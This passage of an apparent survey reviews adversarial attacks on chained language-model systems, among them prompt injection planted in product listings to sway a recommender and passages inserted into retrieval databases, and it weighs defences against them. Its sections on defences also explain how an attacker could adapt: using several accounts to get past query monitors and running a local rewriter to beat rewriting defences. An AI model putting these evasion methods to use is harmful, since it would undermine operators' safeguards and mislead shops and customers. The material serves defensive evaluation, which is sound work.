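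This attack differs from those described so far because the seller changes a document in the system's collection instead of a user's input. Many of the additions also contain instructions for the language model (prompt injection), so they are not adversarial texts in the usual sense of small edits that keep the meaning. But Yin and colleagues recorded how far each altered listing got through the system, which the fact-checking study did not.

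The experiments compared the complete system with a common shortcut in earlier studies, which assumes that the search engine has already retrieved the altered listing. The results are averages over two search engines for products that ranked tenth before the attack.

| Attack | Listing still retrieved | Recommended, search skipped | Recommended, complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOA (a fixed instruction) | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
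| TAP | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| CORE-review | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 71% to 77% | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |

On average, the search engines dropped about a fifth of the altered listings. IOA was affected most, because its added instruction was unrelated to the shopper's query and made the listing a poorer match. CORE-reason did better in the complete system than without the search stage, because its added text tends to repeat the shopper's query, which raises the listing's search ranking.

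Yin and colleagues describe the gradient-based attacks as collapsing in the complete system. But these attacks were already failing without the search stage, so the search engines can't have caused much of the collapse.

Multiplying success rates measured separately for each stage can also give the wrong rate for the whole system. A keyword-based search engine retrieved 50.5% of IOA's listings, and the attack succeeded 41.0% of the time when search was skipped. Multiplying these gives 20.7%, but the actual success rate was 12.0%. For CORE-reason with an embedding-based search engine, the same calculation gives 53.7%, but the actual rate was 59.0%. An edit can affect a listing's position as well as whether it reaches the next stage, and the position affects what that stage does with the listing.

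All these figures come from one shopping dataset, and one language model, Qwen3-8B, handled both the reordering and the recommendations. Different attacks might succeed against a system with different models.

*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) describes an attack that targets both the retrieval and reading steps of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents the system has retrieved. The attacker uses a local language model to write passages, then scores each passage on how likely it is to make the local model answer wrongly and how similar it is to the expected question. Both scores matter because the attack works only if the system retrieves the passage and the passage misleads the model that reads it.

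This is a joint objective, much like the one for attacking a parallel system, but the attacker also needs a way to put passages into the database. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), many attacks on retrieval systems depend on inserting malicious documents. A customer can do that if their reviews become part of the documents the shop's chatbot uses, but not if they can only ask the chatbot questions.

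In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues study how changes to the question affect these systems, which is closer to what an ordinary user could do. They point out that accurate retrieval depends strongly on the quality of the query. A small change to a question could therefore make the system answer from the wrong documents, even if the language model understands the question.

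### What carries over from parallel systems

The attacks on sequential systems assume different kinds of access, and few match that of an outsider who sees only the last output.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and Chen | the input text | the classifier's scores and a translator |
| ACT | the input text | translations and the classifier's logits |
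| Bethany and colleagues | the input claim | true-or-false verdicts |
| TAP and CORE | a product listing | the system's outputs |
| *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* | passages in the database | a local language model |

Success rates from parallel systems don't apply directly to systems whose components run in sequence. If the texts in CEMA's tests had gone through a translator first, it might have removed some of the edits, especially the misspellings, before they reached the classifiers. CEMA's success rates don't show how many of the successful texts would still succeed.

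A text that fools only the translator fails as a joint attack on a parallel system, but it may also succeed against the same models in sequence, where a mistranslation alone can change the final label. The joint success rate on a parallel system is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate for the same models in sequence.

CEMA's procedure could in principle run on a sequential system, because it requires only texts and outputs. The attacker would build the clusters from each review and its final label, without the intermediate outputs. If that label were only a yes or no, it would add very little information to the text's vector, and the clusters might mostly reflect the subject of the reviews. CEMA's published experiments don't test this.

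A tester could compare the parallel and sequential layouts by running the same altered texts through both. The parallel layout would send each English review to a sentiment classifier and a French translator separately. The sequential layout would translate the review into French and then send the translation to a French sentiment classifier. Comparing the results for each review would show which edits the translator removed and which mistranslations changed the final label. The tester should also run the unaltered reviews through both layouts, because translation can change a label without any attack.

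## Defences and how to test them

The shop can clean up a review before any model reads it, retrain the models it owns, limit what each account may send, or compare the models' outputs before acting on them. Published tests cover rewriting and retraining much better than monitoring and comparison, and few of them measure how a defence affects ordinary reviews.

### Rewriting the input

A rewriting defence puts one more model, g, in front of the system. It corrects or rephrases each incoming text, so every task receives g(x) instead of x:

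f(g(x)) = (f1(g(x)), ..., fN(g(x)))

If the rewriter turns "excelent" back into "excellent", it helps both classifiers and the translator. The shop doesn't need access to their internals, but it pays for an extra model call on every review, and each review takes longer to process.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested CoEdIT-XXL, a language model that corrects text, as a defence against CEMA. They asked it to fix spelling and grammar and to improve clarity, concision and readability. They show the results in a chart, without figures in the text, and conclude that CEMA became less effective but still did significant damage. A corrector should remove typos more reliably than synonyms, which contain no mistake to correct. Separate results for the two kinds of edit would show whether this explains why some attacks still succeeded.

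Wang, Liang and colleagues tested two defences against TDOA, sending one version of each text. The first, a "self-reminder", adds warnings about adversarial texts before and after the input. The second uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the input. The table shows attack success rates.

| Victim and dataset | No defence | Self-reminder | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
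| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

The self-reminder adds almost no overhead, but it helped by only 3.5 to 6.8 points and works only on models that follow instructions. Paraphrasing helped more. It stopped almost half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o with Twitter messages, but only about an eighth of those on GPT-4.1 with film reviews. On the three multi-label classifiers, it lowered the average share of lost labels by 7.5 to 25 points.

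The paraphraser may have caused some of the remaining failures. If it turns "a superb film" into "a very good film", the label could move from "very positive" to "positive", which looks like a successful attack. Paraphrasing the unaltered texts would have shown how often this happens, but the published results don't include that control.

Bethany and colleagues put a GPT-4o simplifier in front of their four fact-checking pipelines. They prompted it to keep the meaning, use direct language and remove unnecessary complexity and ambiguous qualifiers.

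| Pipeline | Attack success without simplifier | With simplifier | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

These reductions are large, but the test favoured the defence. The readability scores match those of rewrites that had already succeeded, so Bethany and colleagues seem to have simplified finished texts instead of letting the attacker try again. The attack had also kept those rewrites because the pipeline misclassified them once. Some would probably have been classified correctly the second time even without a simplifier, so the test needs a control that resends them unchanged.

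Removing qualifiers can also change the question. Suppose a user asks whether a city "reportedly" closed ten libraries, and the simplifier drops that word. The pipeline may then correctly answer "false" to a claim the user didn't make.

### Finished texts and live attacks

A rewriter that works well on finished adversarial texts can fail completely when the attacker searches for new ones with the rewriter in place. Wang, Bao and colleagues measured both situations in 2022 on a BERT classifier of film reviews. One defence replaced a random 25% of words with synonyms, and another translated each text into a second language and back. Both ran a spelling checker first.

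The table shows the classifier's accuracy. "Finished" means the attacker made the texts against the undefended classifier, and "live" means every query during the search went through the defence.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler, finished | TextFooler, live | BERT-ATTACK, finished | BERT-ATTACK, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Random synonyms | 90.5% | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
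| Back-translation | 91.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

Back-translation was the better defence against adversarial texts prepared in advance, but it was useless against live attacks. Wang, Bao and colleagues explain that the translator is itself a neural network, so a live attacker can fool it too. A translator also usually returns the same output for the same input, which may help the attacker by keeping the feedback consistent.

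Random synonyms had the opposite effect. They disturbed the scores that the attacks use to rank words, so the live searches did worse than texts made without any knowledge of the defence. But an attacker can avoid this noise by searching on a local substitute, as CEMA and TDOA already do. A tester should therefore judge random synonyms by the lower figures, 59.6% and 35.2%.

Wang, Bao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the random synonyms and, at each step, averaged the classifier's scores over five random rewrites. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.8% with TextFooler and from 65.1% to 59.3% with BERT-ATTACK, which they took as further evidence that the defence was robust. But the finished texts had already lowered accuracy further, to about 60% and 35%, so averaging was not the most damaging attack available. The comparison isn't exact, because the averaging test also included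 a detector that chose which texts to rewrite, but leaving some adversarial texts unchanged is unlikely to have made the attack harder.

The detector was a BERT classifier trained to distinguish ordinary texts from adversarial ones. With the detector, accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, partly because the defence left most of them unchanged. Wang, Bao and colleagues had also trained the sentiment classifier on rewritten texts, which a shop cannot do if it rents its classifier.

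Such a detector is better suited to choosing texts for rewriting than to blocking customers. It caught 89.6% of TextFooler's texts on this dataset, and its reported precision implies that it also flagged 8.8% of ordinary reviews. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 reviews were adversarial, it would flag about 90 of them along with about 870 ordinary ones.

### What rewriting does to the translation

A classifier needs only the gist of a review, but a translator should keep the customer's wording, so a defence that simplifies or corrects the text can harm the translation without changing the label. For example, if a customer writes, "The kettle sort of sparked when I plugged it in," a simplifier may delete "sort of". The sentiment label stays negative, but the staff in Lyon read a French translation that leaves out the customer's uncertainty. A corrector might also replace an unusual product name,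 leaving the staff to look for the wrong model.

Because every task depends on the same rewriter, one mistake by the rewriter can corrupt every output. If it changes "not half bad" to "half bad", the sentiment label, the emotion label and the translation may all be wrong even when no one is attacking the system.

The shop could send the rewritten text to the classifiers and the original to the translator, but then the translator has no protection. It could also translate both versions and show them side by side, which doubles the translation bill. Wang, Liang and colleagues attacked three commercial translators with TDOA but tested their defences only on classification, so their results don't help with this choice.

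To measure the damage, bilingual readers should compare translations of unaltered reviews, with and without the rewriter, against what the customer actually wrote.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the operator attacks its own model, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains the model. This adds no delay when the model is in use. However, if an edit turns praise into criticism and the text keeps its original label, the classifier will be trained on a mistake.

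When Wang, Bao and colleagues used this method against TextFooler on four datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 11–36% to 33–48%, so the models still gave wrong answers to more than half of the attacked texts. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.2 to 1.7 points.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained four BERT classifiers, two on SST5 and two on Emotion, to test the method against CEMA. They again report in general terms that it weakened the attack without stopping it. They built new classifiers because the training details of their main victim models were not public. This is a good reason for the commercial translators, whose customers cannot change the model, but it is less convincing for the downloaded classifiers, since anyone with a model's weights can continue training it on new examples.

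The company that runs a translation service could retrain it on altered sentences, but would need a correct translation of each one. It could not always reuse the original sentence's translation, because some edits, such as replacing "furious" with "upset", require a different French translation.

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) retrained five Bangla sentiment classifiers with three sets of adversarial texts. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded, averaged over the five models and four datasets.

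| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Using every type of attack gave the best results, but by small margins, and all the figures come from a single random seed. The choice of model mattered much more. After retraining, the BAE attack succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT.

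These results don't show how much the retraining helped, because Ahmed and colleagues had not yet run the same test on the original models. Paraphrases succeeded 16.3% of the time against the retrained BanglaBERT models, compared with about 13% in a separate test on one ordinary BanglaBERT classifier. The two tests used different datasets and procedures, so the higher rate is not evidence that retraining did harm.

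Retraining only some components can still help protect a combined system against texts that fool all of them at once. If retraining cuts the attack's success rate against the sentiment classifier from 70% to 30%, at most 30% of texts can fool every component. The French translation may be as bad as before, but the staff will more often have a correct sentiment label that contradicts it.

### Query limits and repeated queries

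A query limit hinders attackers most when they search separately for each text. Suppose the shop allows 50 queries a day per account. HQA-Attack used about 29 queries per film review in CEMA's comparison, so altering 1,000 reviews at that rate would take 580 days. An attacker using CEMA could collect outputs for 100 training texts in two days and submit the 1,000 altered reviews over the next 20 days.

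The limit would barely hinder someone with a single complaint, who could finish an HQA-Attack search on the first day, and it wouldn't stop an attacker with many accounts. Lowering it further does little against CEMA, which still fooled the classifiers about 43% of the time with only ten training queries.

Monitoring for near-identical texts is more selective. The operator stores recent queries, compares each new one with them, and raises an alarm when too many closely resemble one another. For example, an attack that ranks words by deleting each in turn would send seven versions of "The toaster is excellent and heats evenly", each missing one word. Any two of these versions share five words, so even a simple count of shared words would find the cluster.

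A monitor that looks for similar queries would find little in CEMA's training queries, because they are ordinary reviews of different things. If the attacker later alters the same 100 reviews, the monitor might notice up to 100 pairs of original and altered texts. An attacker who trains on other people's reviews would avoid creating these pairs. TDOA is easier to spot when it sends five versions of each text.

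A monitor that compares words won't catch every repeated attempt. In the fact-checking study, successful rewrites were on average 70 to 86 character edits away from the original claims, which averaged only 103 characters. To catch rewrites like these, a monitor would have to compare meanings, but it could then flag honest customers, since hundreds of them may write some version of "great kettle, fast delivery".

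The experiments with CEMA, TDOA and the fact-checking pipelines all treat queries as scarce, but none of them tests an attack against a monitor that can suspend an account. The detector that Wang, Bao and colleagues built examines one text at a time for unnatural wording, so it would miss 50 natural versions of the same review. For a commercial translation API, only the provider could run a full monitor.

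### Checking the outputs against each other

The shop could compare the outputs it already has for each review. It might run a French sentiment classifier on the translation and send the review to an employee if the result differs from the English label. This should catch many attacks that fool only one component.

A joint attack can pass this check if the errors agree, for example when a complaint gets a positive label and a French translation that sounds pleased. The check is also weak against mistranslations that don't change the tone, and most of TransFool's didn't.

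Checking false alarms could take a lot of staff time. If both sentiment classifiers are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will disagree on about 18% of ordinary reviews. A shop with 1,000 reviews a day would have to read about 180 of them. In practice, the classifiers' mistakes would probably overlap more, which would reduce the number.

Bethany and colleagues list consistency checking as future work, and the CEMA and TDOA experiments don't include it. So these studies report no detection or false-alarm rates for comparing a text's sentiment with that of its translation.

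A related check, supported only by indirect evidence, compares a classifier's answers before and after rewriting. Wang, Bao and colleagues suggest using changes in the answer to help their detector. When they back-translated finished TextFooler texts, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 76.6%, so the answer must have changed on at least 40% of the texts. On unaltered texts, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, but more than 1.1% of the answers may have changed, because new mistakes and corrections cancel out in the average. A tester can count the changed answers directly.

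### Testing again with the defence in place

A fair re-test uses the same reviews before and after the operator adds the defence:

1. Send the unaltered reviews through both versions of the system. Record each task's accuracy, the share of reviews that every task handles correctly, and the added cost and delay.
2. Attack the undefended system, save the adversarial texts, and send them through the defended one. Resend them to the undefended system too, to see how many fail by chance.
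3. Attack the defended system from the beginning, with an attacker who knows how the defence works.
4. Compare the joint success rates before and after, along with the rates for each task. Use the more successful of the two attacks on the defended system.

The third step depends on the defence. Against a rewriter, an attacker using CEMA should collect training outputs from the defended system, run a similar rewriter locally, and keep only candidates that still fool the substitutes after rewriting. Against a retrained classifier, the attacker needs fresh outputs and a new substitute. Against a query monitor, the attacker should use several accounts and mix ordinary reviews into the queries. If the system compares its outputs, an attack should count as successful only if the wrong answers also pass the comparison.

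Accuracy on ordinary text is as important to measure as resistance to attack. Suppose that, without a defence, the system gets every task right on 80 of 100 unaltered reviews, and an attack makes every task fail on 32. With a rewriter, those numbers fall to 74 and 12. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 reviews are adversarial, the rewriter prevents about 20 joint failures but adds at least one error to about 590 honest reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are, since a slightly wrong emotion label matters much less than a missed report of an electric shock.

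The published tests leave out much of this.

| Study | Accuracy on unaltered text with the defence | Attacker who adapts to the defence | Joint success across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues (CEMA) | no | none described | no |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues (TDOA) | no | no | no, one task at a time |
| Bethany and colleagues | no | no | no, final verdict only |
| Wang, Bao and colleagues | yes | yes | no, one task at a time |
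| Ahmed and colleagues | no | yes, attacks query the retrained models | no, one task at a time |

Only the CEMA tests cover a system with several different tasks, and they could have supplied the joint success rates without extra queries. Anyone who repeats them should save every output for each text, with and without the corrector, because a defence can lower every separate success rate but leave the joint rate almost unchanged if it stops attacks that fooled only one model.
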